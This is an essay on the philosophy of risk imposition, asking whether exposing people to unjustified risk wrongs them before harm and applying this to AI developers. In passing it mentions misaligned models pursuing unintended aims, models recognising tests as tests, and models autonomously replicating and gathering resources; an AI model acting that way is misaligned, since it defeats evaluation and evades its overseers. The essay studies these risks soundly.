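# Wrongful AI risk: whether imposing a risk wrongs people before any harm, and what a bystander prevents

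## Risk, harm and wrong: the question and the AI case

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with actions whose results nobody knows in advance. Much of it concerns actions that expose other people to a chance of injury or death, such as driving or running a chemical plant. Some philosophers and legal theorists think that exposing people to an unjustified risk wrongs them immediately, while others think it wrongs them only if the harm occurs. Which view is right matters to anyone who could reduce such a risk, because it affects what they would be preventing. It also matters for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, some of which publicly acknowledge that their products could cause a catastrophe.

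### The sleeping housemate

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, starts from a case called Roulette. While Target is asleep, her housemate, Shooter, points a gun at her and pulls the trigger in a round of Russian roulette. The gun does not fire, and Shooter never plays again. If Target heard about it the next morning, she might be frightened, fit a lock to her door or move out, and Bowen grants that any of this might harm her. But such harm would come later, if at all, so suppose that Target never finds out.

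Almost everyone thinks Shooter did something terrible. It is harder to say what, because we can make four different judgements about the case, and some can be true while others are false.

Bowen uses a standard definition of harm, on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off, all things considered, than she would have been without it. In Roulette, Target wakes up exactly as well off as if Shooter had stayed in her own room, so there is no bad outcome unless being at risk is itself bad for a person, which some philosophers believe and Bowen denies. This definition of harm is morally neutral. A tree that falls on someone harms her whether the wind or a person brought it down, and someone who justifiably fights off an attacker still harms the attacker.

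Whether Shooter was *permitted* to pull the trigger is a separate question, and the outcome does not seem to settle it. Once the cylinder had stopped spinning, an empty chamber was certain to come up, so given all the facts, the gun could not have killed Target. But nobody in the room knew which chamber would come up. With one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, the chance of death on their evidence was one in six, and that chance makes the act look impermissible. Philosophers call this evidence-relative risk, the probability of harm given the evidence available when someone acts, whatever later turns out to be true.

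Wronging someone is a narrower idea than acting impermissibly. To wrong a person is to fail to treat her as she was entitled to be treated, so that she in particular has a complaint. Someone who poisons the last colony of a rare beetle that nobody owns may well act impermissibly, but it is hard to name a person with a special complaint. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that playing Russian roulette on a sleeping victim is different, because the victim would see it as a violation of his rights and not merely as impermissible. As signs of this, Smith cites that no amount of fun for the shooter could justify the act, that the victim or a third party could justifiably have used force, even extreme force, to stop it, and that the shooter would deserve punishment unless he had a strong reason or excuse.

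These signs are suggestive, but Smith offers them only as defeasible evidence. People may also use some force to stop a vandal from wrecking something that belongs to nobody, and states punish much conduct that has no particular victim. A philosopher who denies that Shooter wronged Target can accept everything on Smith's list and explain it by how dangerous and pointless the act was.

An infringement is any act against a right, and a violation is an infringement without sufficient justification. Smith gives the example of a person who suddenly falls ill and takes a life-saving drug from someone else's stockpile because there is no time to ask. That person infringes the owner's right but does not violate it. Shooter has no comparable justification, so if Target had a right not to face the gun, Shooter violated it.

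Blame, finally, is about Shooter and her state of mind. If somebody had secretly drugged her into a delirium, Target would have faced the same gun, but most people would blame Shooter far less, or not at all. Conversely, someone who thinks that Shooter did not wrong Target can still blame her as severely as if the gun had gone off.

### Three accounts of what Shooter did

A *risk imposition* is an act that exposes others to a chance of harm they would not otherwise have faced. When no harm, fear or disruption follows, it is a *pure* risk imposition, a phrase that both Bowen and Smith trace to Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks". The roulette case is designed to be pure. Real cases seldom are, but pure cases are useful because they remove everything except the risk that could explain why the act matters.

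The definition covers much innocent behaviour. As Smith observes, a man who makes toast exposes his neighbour to a tiny risk of dying in a fire, but the neighbour has no right that he refrain. The dispute is therefore mainly about *unjustified* risk impositions, and what makes one unjustified is a separate problem.

The first of three positions is the harm-based account, which holds that a risky act wrongs people only if the harm it risked occurs. On this view, Shooter behaved abominably but did not wrong Target, because the chamber was empty.

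On the completed-wrong account, someone who imposes an unjustified risk on people wrongs them as soon as they impose it, whatever happens later. So Shooter wronged Target by pulling the trigger, even though the chamber was empty.

On the mixed account, imposing a risk is one wrong, and any harm that results is a further or graver one. Shooter has already wronged Target, and would have wronged her again, or more seriously, if the gun had fired.

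The same difference appears in a case on a much larger scale. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) recalls the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Manhattan Project physicists were still somewhat unsure whether a detonation might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Häggström stresses that the people in charge did not know this at the time.

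The test's fallout harmed people, but the danger of ignition, taken alone, wronged nobody on the harm-based account. On the other two accounts, if the physicists had no sufficient justification, imposing that danger wronged nearly everyone alive in 1945, most of whom died without ever hearing of it. Some readers will see this as a serious charge that history has overlooked, and others as a sign that the idea of a wrong has been stretched too far.

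### A bystander and two dangers

We can add a visitor standing in the doorway. She is a *bystander*, someone who could reduce the risk but neither imposes it nor has a special duty to the people exposed to it. She knocks the gun from Shooter's hand before Shooter pulls the trigger. Afterwards she opens the cylinder and finds that the hammer would have fallen on an empty chamber.

Nearly everyone will think the visitor did the right thing, and she had excellent reason to do it given her evidence, yet she saved no life. Bowen points out that this is a problem for theories of defensive force. Most of them permit hurting an attacker only in proportion to the harm averted, and if being at risk is not a harm, there was no harm to avert in a pure case. One reply is that the visitor prevented a wrong. Whether she can give that reply depends on which of the three accounts is true.

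But Roulette cannot show how much the wrong matters to her, because it involves both a wrong and a danger of death. To separate them, we need a second danger of the same size that involves no wrongdoer. A *natural risk* is a danger that no agent creates, such as an asteroid or a naturally arising pandemic. Suppose two dangers each have a 2% chance of coming about, and a bystander can reduce only one of them to 1%. One comes from a company developing AI and the other from nature, and either would kill the same people.

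Everything else is equal. The deaths would come at the same time and be equally painful, and the intervention costs the same and is equally certain to work. Either way, the bystander takes one percentage point off the chance that these people die. If she has more reason to work on the developer's danger, that must be because somebody is imposing it. The figures are made up for easy arithmetic, and the comparison doesn't depend on their being realistic.

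Unlike the visitor in the doorway, this bystander does not stop anyone. The developer goes ahead and continues to expose people to a 1% chance of death. So even if the completed-wrong account is correct, it is less obvious here than in the bedroom case that the bystander has prevented a wrong.

Few of the people who work on AI risk are bystanders in the strict sense. A private donor may be one, or an academic with no ties to the industry. A government is not, because it has a special duty to protect its citizens. Nor is an employee of the developer, who is helping to impose the risk, and any reason they have to reduce it is partly a reason to stop taking part.

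### Why AI raises the question now

Bowen and Smith write about revolvers and toasters, so applying their terms to AI companies goes beyond their examples. Häggström makes a similar extension. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a lifting bridge and asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding in 2025 whether to release the model GPT-5. In the AI case, nobody has reliable probabilities, and the possible benefits and losses are both vastly greater. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, had sought permission from very few of the eight billion people concerned, or perhaps none. Whether benefits on that scale could justify the risk to each of those people is a separate question,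 but the comparison establishes that a risk imposition can have all of humanity as its Target, including many people who know no more about the risk than a sleeping woman would.

The developers themselves say that the risk is above zero. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a grade for the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, which is roughly a model's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". On 1 September, in its safety assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it put the risk at "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The grade was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, and the commentator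 Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that grade in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety assessment. These judgements are evidence-relative in the sense that Roulette requires, because the grade rose when the company became less sure, although no catastrophe had occurred. Anthropic's "low" is not a percentage and should not be equated with the 2% in the comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists ways in which the assessment could be mistaken, including that models may recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes.

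Employees have given a stronger warning than the grades did. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, warns of "a real risk" that AI development speeds up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One copy of the letter carries 1,171 names, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 the day after publication. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI said in a company statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that it believes AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Neither the letter nor the statement admits wrongdoing. The letter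 says competitive pressure keeps companies from slowing down alone, and a signatory could consistently hold that the work is justified, or that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. But after 2026 these companies could not claim to be unaware of the risk, just as Shooter could hardly claim not to know that there was a bullet in the gun.

If the catastrophe never comes, the danger of it will have been close to a pure risk imposition, though not perfectly pure, since people are already afraid of AI and some have rearranged their lives around that fear. If it does come, and is as bad as Häggström fears, there may be nobody left to hold anyone to account. With road accidents and faulty drugs, people can wait to see who gets hurt and sort out the complaints afterwards. That may not be possible with AI, so it matters more than usual whether people already have a complaint.

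The question for the bystander who can reduce one danger therefore has two parts. The first is whether, by lowering the developer's risk from 2% to 1%, she prevents some wrong as well as reducing the chance of deaths. The second is whether preventing a wrong, if she does, adds anything to the reason she already had, that people might die.

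## The view that only actual harm wrongs people

On the harm-based account, Target has no complaint against Shooter, because the gun did not fire and nothing happened to her. This can sound callous, but there is a serious case for it. Much of that case comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who looked for a general right against risk and did not find one she could accept.

### Thomson's doubts about a right against risk

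Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, accepts what she calls the Harm Thesis, on which every person has a claim that other people not harm her. A claim is a right that one person holds against another, and people can infringe one without being at fault. In one of her examples, a man comes home, flips a light switch and, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, badly burns someone. She thinks he infringed the victim's claim even though he was not careless.

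Thomson's earlier essay "Imposing Risks" has a similar case, in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She held that she ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove. These claims are hard to reconcile, since turning on the stove was all she did. But many people will recognise the thought that what happened to the neighbour bears on his complaint, while what she could have known bears on whether she may turn on the stove.

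Thomson thinks it would help moral theory if we could add a Risk Thesis, on which people also have claims against others putting them at risk of harm. Suppose a landowner throws a log onto the highway without caring where it lands. A man who walks to work that way every morning sees it in time and doesn't trip. We want to say that the landowner acted wrongly, and the Risk Thesis would explain why: he infringed the walker's claim without a good enough reason.

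The thesis runs into difficulty when Thomson asks who else had a claim against the landowner. Some people use the road only now and then. Another man was in Hong Kong that day, but he might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. If every risk counts, however small, the landowner infringed a claim of everyone in the universe who could have reached that stretch of road, and anyone who makes toast infringes claims in a similar way. Restricting the thesis to high risks would require saying how high, and it would still be unclear how to measure a risk. The walker might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck, so Thomson concludes that there is no such thing as *the* harm he risked, and therefore no such thing as the size of his risk.

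The measurement problem looks like the weakest of these. An actuary would list the possible injuries and give each a probability. Thomson grants that the problem doesn't arise in Russian roulette, because a player with *n* bullets in *m* chambers imposes an *n* in *m* chance of death.

She argues that we can explain why roulette is wrong without a right against risk, even though the case seemed to call for one. Playing it on an unsuspecting man is wrong because it imposes a high risk of death on him and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible. We already count a probable benefit in favour of an act, even when the benefit never arrives, so we can count a probable harm against an act in the same way. On her account, this explains why the act was wrong "without appeal to a claim" of the victim's.

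### Why risk is not damage

Thomson thinks it is a bad argument to say that a small chance of death is a greater harm than a certain bruise because people often prefer the bruise. If being at risk were itself a harm, the Harm Thesis would already give people a right against it. But she sees no reason to think the roulette victim was harmed by the game if he never learns about it, and a preference for the bruise does not provide one.

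The legal philosopher Stephen Perry explains the same verdict through a theory of harm. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), he holds that an event harms someone only if it makes one of her interests worse than it was before. (Bowen's definition compares her instead with how she would otherwise have been, but the two agree about Roulette.) Only certain core interests count, such as those in health, freedom of movement and dignity. Other interests are derivative. For example, because someone has an interest in keeping her leg unbroken, she also has an interest in nobody trying to break it or doing things that might break it. If somebody acts against these derivative interests and the leg stays whole, Perry's "strong intuition" is that she has suffered no harm.

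An intuition is weak support, but Perry also puts the burden of proof on those who think that risk is damage. Showing that risking sets back *some* interest isn't enough, since not every setback is a harm. They have to argue that an interest we have only for the sake of the leg is, for some purposes at least, as important as the leg.

Perry does not endorse the harm-based account. He thinks people can have a right that others not try to injure them, or not expose them to certain risks, and that someone could violate this right without doing any harm. Such a right would have a practical point, because respecting it usually prevents injury. His argument supports the conclusion that Shooter did no damage. To conclude that she did not wrong Target, a defender of the harm-based account would also need a reason to think that a risky act can wrong people only by damaging them.

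### The argument from ignorance

The nature of probability seems to offer such a reason. Applied to Roulette, the argument runs as follows.

1. When Shooter pulls the trigger, the cylinder has already stopped. "One in six" describes what people in the room know about the gun, and the gun itself is either going to fire or not.
2. Someone who knew every fact would have no use for the number. She would see a loaded chamber or an empty one, and therefore a death or no death.
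3. In this case she would see an empty chamber. If she listed everything Target lost, that night or later, the list would be blank.
4. A risky act wrongs a person only if it takes or damages something that she had a claim to keep.
5. So Shooter did not wrong Target.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who opposes the harm-based account, says that from an omniscient perspective "risk just disappears". Bowen, who quotes the phrase, replies that being fully informed can mean knowing all the circumstances or knowing the outcome as well. Suppose a man has an allergy that gives him a reaction to cherries half the time. Before he eats a slice of cherry pie, someone could know all about the allergy and still not know whether this slice will cause a reaction. Risk disappears only for someone who also knows the outcome. Bowen concedes that if everything follows from earlier causes, complete knowledge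 of the circumstances might reveal the outcome too.

But the first two steps fail if the world contains real chance. If the revolver were replaced with a device that fires if a certain atom decays in the next minute, and nothing in the present settled whether it would, even a person who knew every present fact would see a genuine chance of death. A defender of the harm-based account would presumably still deny that the shooter wronged the sleeper if the atom did not decay, because the sleeper lost nothing. The ignorance in step 1 therefore matters less than it seemed to, and the conclusion depends mostly on step 4.

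Step 4 is hard to defend in a general form. Thomson herself thinks that hitting a man with a log infringes his claim even if it doesn't hurt him, because it is a trespass. She thinks any harm infringes a further claim. So an act can wrong a person without damaging him. A defender can reply that trespass does something to the man, since the log touches him, whereas nothing touched Target. This difference is real, but it is harder to say whether it matters so much, since most people would far rather have a stranger tap them with a log than play roulette on them.

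### Is it enough to call Shooter reckless?

The account doesn't clear Shooter altogether, and it would be hopeless if it did. Anyone who holds it can accept Thomson's explanation of why the act was impermissible. They can also accept Parr and Slavny's (2019) observation, in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, that if doing something is wrong, then risking doing it is sometimes wrong too. Killing Target would have wronged her, and Shooter took a one in six chance of killing her. That can make pulling the trigger impermissible without making it a wrong to Target.

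Blame is even less of a problem for this view. Alexander and Ferzan (2009), in a book on how criminal law would look if it punished people only as they deserve, argue that a person's culpability depends on the risks she believes she is imposing and her reasons for imposing them, not on the harm that results. On their theory, someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's life is equally culpable whether or not the gun fires. A state could impose the same prison sentence in either case without deciding that there was a victim when the gun didn't fire.

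Thomson's explanation works, however, only if we measure the roulette risk by what Shooter knew. In one version of Thomson's light-switch case, the flash of electricity misses the woman next door. Thomson is inclined to say that the man still imposed a high risk, even though nobody could have known, because the coincidences were already in place when he touched the switch. If we treat the revolver the same way, the cylinder's position was also in place when Shooter pulled the trigger, so Shooter imposed no risk at all. There is then no high risk to explain why the act was wrong.

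So a defender of the harm-based account should judge permissibility by the evidence people have when they act, and wronging by what actually happens. Using both standards is coherent because a rule about what we may do has to be usable by people who don't know the outcome, while complaints usually come later, when everyone knows it.

The harm-based account can explain the role of consent, which is one of the features that normally go with having been wronged. If Target had woken up and agreed to play, Shooter's act would look quite different, and nobody else could have given that agreement for her. A right of Target's therefore seems to have been at stake all along, but it could have been her right not to be killed. By agreeing to the game, she may waive her complaint if the gun fires, and then Shooter no longer risks wronging her.

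Apology is harder for the harm-based account to explain. Suppose that ten years later Target finds a recording of that night. Most people would expect her to ask Shooter, "How could you do that to me?", and would think Shooter owes her an answer that Shooter does not owe the neighbours. On the harm-based account, the most Target can say is that Shooter nearly wronged her. A near wrong can still matter. Thomson points out that a man who nearly injures someone by accident will shudder for years afterwards, and that it is rational for him to do so. It would be rational for Target too. But someone who was nearly robbed has no claim to get her purse back, and if Shooter only nearly wronged Target, it is unclear what Shooter has to apologise to her for.

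### Evidence that turns out to be misleading

Critics of the argument from ignorance object to its idea of risk. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) describes a couple who are told that their child will face a risk of severe birth defects unless they take a drug for at least six months before conceiving. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. If there is good reason to believe that the child carries none of the dangerous mutations, he may then seem never to have been at risk.

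Kumar thinks this is a mistake, because risk in the sense that matters is "an epistemic concept", a probability relative to a body of evidence. A man who wants to know his chance of going bald before fifty looks at men of a similar age and background. In theory he could ask about men who match him in every relevant fact, but he could never find out the answer. Given the advice the parents had, their child was at risk, and what they learned later shows only that they were lucky.

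This is a good reply to the claim that risk disappears. It also means that an omniscient observer would not overlook the risk in Roulette, because she would know what Shooter knew, and given that knowledge the chance was one in six.

To conclude from this that someone is wronged, Kumar relies on *contractualism*, the theory that people must act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On his version, one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as she was entitled to expect. Whether she is harmed makes no difference to whether she is wronged, although it may affect what the wrongdoer owes her. Kumar imagines a driver who speeds past while you are teaching your child to ride a bicycle. The car is gone before either of you can react, but Kumar thinks the driver wronged you both.

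A defender of the harm-based account can accept everything Kumar says about risk and still ask what the cyclist lost. Kumar thinks people are entitled to a certain kind of conduct from others, while his opponent thinks they are entitled only to come through unharmed. The speeding driver is a better case for settling this than the parents. If the parents had waited six months, they would almost certainly have had a different child, so the child they had owes his existence to their refusal to wait. Kumar's paper is largely about that complication, which the driver's case avoids. It seems natural to say that the driver wronged the cyclist, though one could deny it.

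### Whose evidence?

If risk is relative to evidence, we need to know whose evidence counts. There are three broad options. *Belief-relative* risk is the probability that the person acting assigned to the harm. *Evidence-relative* risk, as before, is the harm's probability given the available evidence, whatever she believed. *Fact-relative* risk is its probability given all the facts, which is always 100% or 0% in a world without real chance.

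Oberdiek defends the evidence-relative option in his book *Imposing Risk*. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he thinks a standard based on beliefs is too lenient on people who impose risks and protects the people exposed too weakly, while a standard based on facts is too strict. He measures risk from the viewpoint of a reasonable person, who has a duty to take reasonable care to investigate before acting. Perry argues in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* that, on such a view, the size of the risk one person imposed on another depends on what someone in that position *ought* to have known, which is partly a moral question that measurement alone cannot settle.

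The 1945 Trinity atomic bomb test shows how much the three options can differ. On the facts, the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere was zero, so nobody was ever in danger from ignition. The chance would still have been zero if the physicists had never investigated, or if they had concluded that the odds were even and gone ahead anyway. A standard based only on the facts would treat the real test and both hypothetical ones the same, so it is useless for judging how people behaved.

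The real physicists did consider ignition, but on the belief-relative option, a project leader who never considered it would have imposed no risk of it. People would therefore benefit from not thinking about the risks.

On the evidence-relative option, the chance was small but above zero, and it is hard to be more precise. The report that Häggström quotes is dated 1946, so it may not match the evidence available in July 1945. Nor could anyone have estimated the chance from past cases, as we can with baldness in men, because there had been no earlier nuclear tests. The report also says that more work was desirable, which raises the question of whether the physicists should have done that work before the test. Perry's point applies here. With all life on Earth at stake, a reasonable person would presumably have investigated for much longer than before an ordinary explosion, though a wartime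 government would have seen a drawback in every month of delay.

Trinity also differs from Roulette in a way that helps the harm-based account. If Shooter played every night, she would probably kill Target within a week or so, but the physicists could have repeated their test for a thousand years without igniting the atmosphere. Shooter was lucky not to kill Target, while the physicists just didn't know that the laws of nature ruled out the disaster from the start. It is less natural to say that people have a complaint about a disaster that could never have happened.

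AI may be more like the Trinity test in this respect. Whether a particular training method produces a model that turns against people is probably mostly a fact about the method that nobody yet knows, rather than a matter of chance each time, as in Russian roulette. A developer whose model causes no harm may later find out that there was never any danger.

Informed people currently disagree widely about the level of risk. Häggström puts it "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", whereas Anthropic grades the risk from its latest model as "low". The two judgements are not quite comparable, since Anthropic's covers only its own model, but they are far enough apart that the choice of standard matters.

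Applying these standards to AI companies is again an extension. If the size of the risk depends on the developer's own belief, a company can reduce the risk it imposes just by becoming more optimistic. If it depends on the facts, nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known. The remaining option is the evidence, but a developer has evidence that outsiders lack, such as internal test results and unreleased models. It seems right to hold the developer to all the evidence it has, plus whatever a serious effort would have uncovered. It should also count other people's disagreement as evidence. A company that puts the risk at one in a thousand, and knows that careful people put it above one in ten, has some reason to think its own estimate is too low.

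This makes it hard to say how large a risk any developer is imposing. Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about the risk, because they disagree about how hard the developer should have looked. Häggström thinks that before releasing a model, developers should have to show that the risk is small.

Defenders of the harm-based account can claim an advantage here. They face the same difficulty when they ask whether a developer acted permissibly, but to say whom it wronged, they only need to know who gets hurt, not how likely the harm was.

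### If nothing happens, and if everyone dies

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds the wording eerily similar to that of the physicists. OpenAI released GPT-4, and no catastrophe followed. On the harm-based account, the risk of catastrophe therefore wronged nobody, whatever the odds looked like at the time, though the release may have wronged people in other ways. If AI development as a whole also avoids catastrophe, the account implies that its catastrophic risk will have wronged nobody either.

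This result weakens the account less than its critics might expect, because a defender can still call a company reckless and support strict laws. Thomson points out that not every log on a highway endangers someone, but the danger rises sharply if everybody may throw logs there, so a town can ban the practice without supposing that each log infringes somebody's claim. A government could license AI developers on similar grounds. Thomson also makes the less comfortable point that if the town had set aside a stretch of road for dumping, the landowner would have done nothing wrong, even though the walker passes every day. Legal permission seems a tolerable excuse for leaving logs, but it would not excuse roulette, where the risk of death is high enough to make the act wrong with or without a law. People who disagree about the size of AI risk will also disagree about which of the two cases it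 resembles.

A greater problem is how much the account leaves to luck. Suppose one developer checks everything anyone could check and reduces the risk of catastrophe to one in a million, but the catastrophe happens anyway. Another ignores a risk of one in ten, and no catastrophe happens. On the Harm Thesis, the careful developer infringes the claims of everyone its system kills, while the careless one infringes nobody's. We can blame the careless developer much more, but on this view it wronged none of the eight billion people it put at risk.

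Nor can they get an answer while the gamble is going on. Someone who objects to AI development today can say that a company is acting impermissibly, and that it will have wronged her if she dies as a result. She cannot yet say that it *is* wronging her. Her objection is the same one that a person in no danger could make. The law of negligence puts accident victims in a similar position, since, as Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, explain before arguing against the rule, unreasonable risk alone gives nobody grounds to sue. (This is Ronen Perry, not Stephen.)

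If the catastrophe kills everyone, the harm-based account implies that whoever imposed the risk without justification wronged every one of the dead, which is the verdict most people would want. That verdict does not cover the people who would have been born later. Kumar thinks that we can wrong future generations by risking their lives, but says that if nobody of the relevant kind ever exists, the risky choice wronged none of them, even though it was still wrong.

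People can be wronged even if nobody survives to complain or be compensated, so the lack of survivors after an extinction does not refute the view that only actual harm wrongs people. Someone who murders a hermit with no family wrongs him even if no one ever finds out, and causing human extinction would likewise wrong each of the eight billion people killed.

Extinction does weaken the account's reason for judging complaints by outcomes, which was that people usually complain later, when the facts are known. Before an extinction, nobody can know whether she has a complaint, and afterwards nobody is left to make one. People could complain only if the dying took long enough for them to work out who caused it.

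## The view that being put at risk is itself a harm

Even if a risky act can wrong people only by harming them, they might have a complaint before the outcome is known, because exposure to the risk might itself be a harm. On this view, Shooter harmed Target by pulling the trigger, even if the chamber was empty. Someone exposed to a reckless AI project has likewise already lost something, however the project turns out.

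Rowe points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that many people think wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed. If being put at risk is itself a harm, far more people could claim compensation.

Defenders of the view mostly rely on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a legitimate interest. They disagree about which interest a risk sets back and when.

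### Frustrated desires

The simplest answer, given in Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), is that people do not want to be at risk. In a passage that Rowe quotes, she writes that people have "a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks" and that imposing such a risk lowers the victim's welfare. On this account, Target loses the satisfaction of a desire as soon as the risk exists, even if she never finds out. Similarly, most people don't want their friends to mock them behind their backs, and many would think it bad for them even if they never heard about it.

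Critics respond with a dilemma about which desires count. Stephen Perry objects to counting a person's actual desires because people can want almost anything, including danger, so risk won't always harm them. Oberdiek adds that people often want what is bad for them, such as cherry pie when they don't know they are allergic to cherries. If we instead count only the desires people would have if fully informed, the risk disappears, as Oberdiek says it does from an omniscient perspective.

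Bowen thinks the account survives both objections. A theory that makes a good life depend on what a person wants is supposed to give different verdicts for people who want different things, so Perry has described the theory without refuting it. Getting the pie can be good for someone in one respect, because she wanted it, and still bad overall, because the allergic reaction frustrates many of her other desires. And full information need not include the outcome, as Bowen's allergy case showed, so the risk need not disappear.

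Bowen's own objection is harder to answer: only desires for things wanted for their own sake matter to a person's welfare. Suppose Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never goes. He got the snow he wanted, but it seems to have done him no good. Or suppose someone wants an apple and needs a ladder to reach it. If satisfying every desire made her better off, needing a ladder and finding one would be better for her than having the apple within reach, because she would get two things she wanted instead of one. Target presumably wants not to be at risk because she wants not to be shot. Since nobody shot her, on Bowen's view she was not harmed by being put at risk against her wishes.

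Bowen tests whether someone could want to avoid risk for its own sake by imagining a woman who doesn't mind whether she is harmed, because she would be fully compensated, including for any anxiety. If she still wanted not to be at risk, her desire would be hard to understand. Some people may have such a desire anyway, but on the desire account, roulette would then harm them and not the ordinary person who just wants to stay alive. What Shooter did surely matters in both cases. This is a serious problem for the desire account as an explanation of why risk matters, though risk could still sometimes harm people. *Undesirably risky affairs* (Zhou 2024) still defends the account while acknowledging that it is "widely unpopular".

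Rowe asks when the harm of being put at risk would occur. In Rowe's example, Beth points a gun at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and suspects nothing. She has connected it to a lottery machine with twenty balls, and it fires if the machine draws number 13. The risk exists only while the balls are tumbling, so any harm from the risk itself must occur then. But suppose a perfect predictor foresees that 13 won't come up. A guardian who knew this and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe argues that if the risk itself were harming Adam, it would be worth paying something to stop it.

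Stefánsson replies in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that an objective risk is the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as anyone could be. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner would agree with the predictor, so Adam was never at risk and the case proves nothing. If perfect prediction is impossible, Adam may be at risk, and Rowe has given no reason why the guardian should refuse to pay. Risk in this sense depends on facts outside anyone's mind, just as hot weather can make a run unsafe for someone whether or not she has looked at a thermometer.

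This is a good answer to Rowe, but it seems to imply that Shooter does no harm in Roulette, because an ideal reasoner who knew where the cylinder had stopped would put the chance of a shot at zero. A defender could say that the bullet's position isn't one of the relevant facts, but would then have to explain why not. The same difficulty arises for AI if a model's training method settles in advance whether it is dangerous.

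### Closed options

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, thinks that being put at risk can harm people by reducing their autonomy. He follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom living autonomously requires a range of worthwhile options. Suppose someone sets a trap on a path. Walking there is no longer a safe option, even if nobody steps in the trap or knows about it. With enough traps, there would be nowhere safe to go. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can narrow a person's future in the same way without affecting her body, her property or her peace of mind. The loss begins when the option becomes unsafe and presumably ends when it becomes safe again. He accepts that not every risk has this effect, since a trap in a remote forest doesn't reduce the autonomy of someone who spends her life in a city.

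It is hard to say which option Shooter closed, because Target was asleep. Bowen imagines a woman choosing between two doors, each leading to a further choice. Somebody has secretly locked door B, but she picks door A and then chooses freely between the two things behind it. The lock didn't spoil this second choice, even if it spoiled the first. Similarly, Shooter could have deprived Target of every later choice, but took none away.

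A Jotwell review of Oberdiek's article describes a revolver aimed at an unsuspecting diner. After the click, the reviewer observes, the diner's options "return to where they were". A defender of the view could answer that a temporary loss is still a loss. If someone locks a woman in her bedroom from midnight to six and she sleeps through it, it is natural to say that for six hours she was not free to leave. But pulling a trigger takes a fraction of a second, and it would be odd if the trouble with Russian roulette were that staying put was unsafe for that long.

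An example in a comment published with the review makes the account look even odder. A gun will kill you only if you stay in your chair, and a contraption will kill you only if you leave it. The contraption closes every option except staying, while the gun closes only that one. But if you plan to sit there for a while, the gun is a much worse threat.

Some victims also have no options to lose. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, gives the example of someone who fires at a person in a coma, and Bowen adds babies and people in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease. Rowe objects that Oberdiek measures risk by a reasonable person's evidence, and evidence can't remove an option. If Beth reasonably believes that her gun may fire a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake, Adam's bench is still safe.

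Oberdiek can concede much of this, because he claims only that risks *can* diminish autonomy. His account is most convincing when a danger lasts and is confined to one place. If someone secretly poisons a lake, swimming there stops being a safe option for the whole summer. A global catastrophe caused by AI fits less well, because it would reach people wherever they went. A 2% chance of it leaves no safer option and makes every option slightly worse, which may not count as closing any of them.

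Even when a risk does close off options, people don't usually complain about losing them. Placani points out that the target of an attempted murder would object that someone had tried to kill her, and would hardly dwell on having been unable to step safely to the left. Similarly, Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, observes that people asked what was wrong with a game of Russian roulette say that the shooter could have killed someone. Their complaint is about the death that might have happened, not about a separate harm that the risk had already done. Maheshwari does not think this refutes the autonomy account, since an act can be wrong for several reasons.

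### Dignity and fear

Placani thinks some risks set back a person's interest in dignity, which she understands as an interest in being treated with the respect due to an equal. In her example, a daughter aims a gun at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a car gets in the way. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off because her daughter has made her a target. This view also gives Placani an answer to Perry, because dignity is one of the interests he counts as core.

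Placani defends this view only for people who impose a risk because they want the harm to happen. She contrasts them with the organiser of a drag race who puts obstacles on the track to make it more exciting but would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Shooter, who seems to have wanted only a round of roulette, is more like the organiser than the daughter. So are AI developers, who presumably do not want a catastrophe. Placani says reckless and negligent risks can also damage people's dignity, but she doesn't work out which ones do, and the case against a developer would depend on that.

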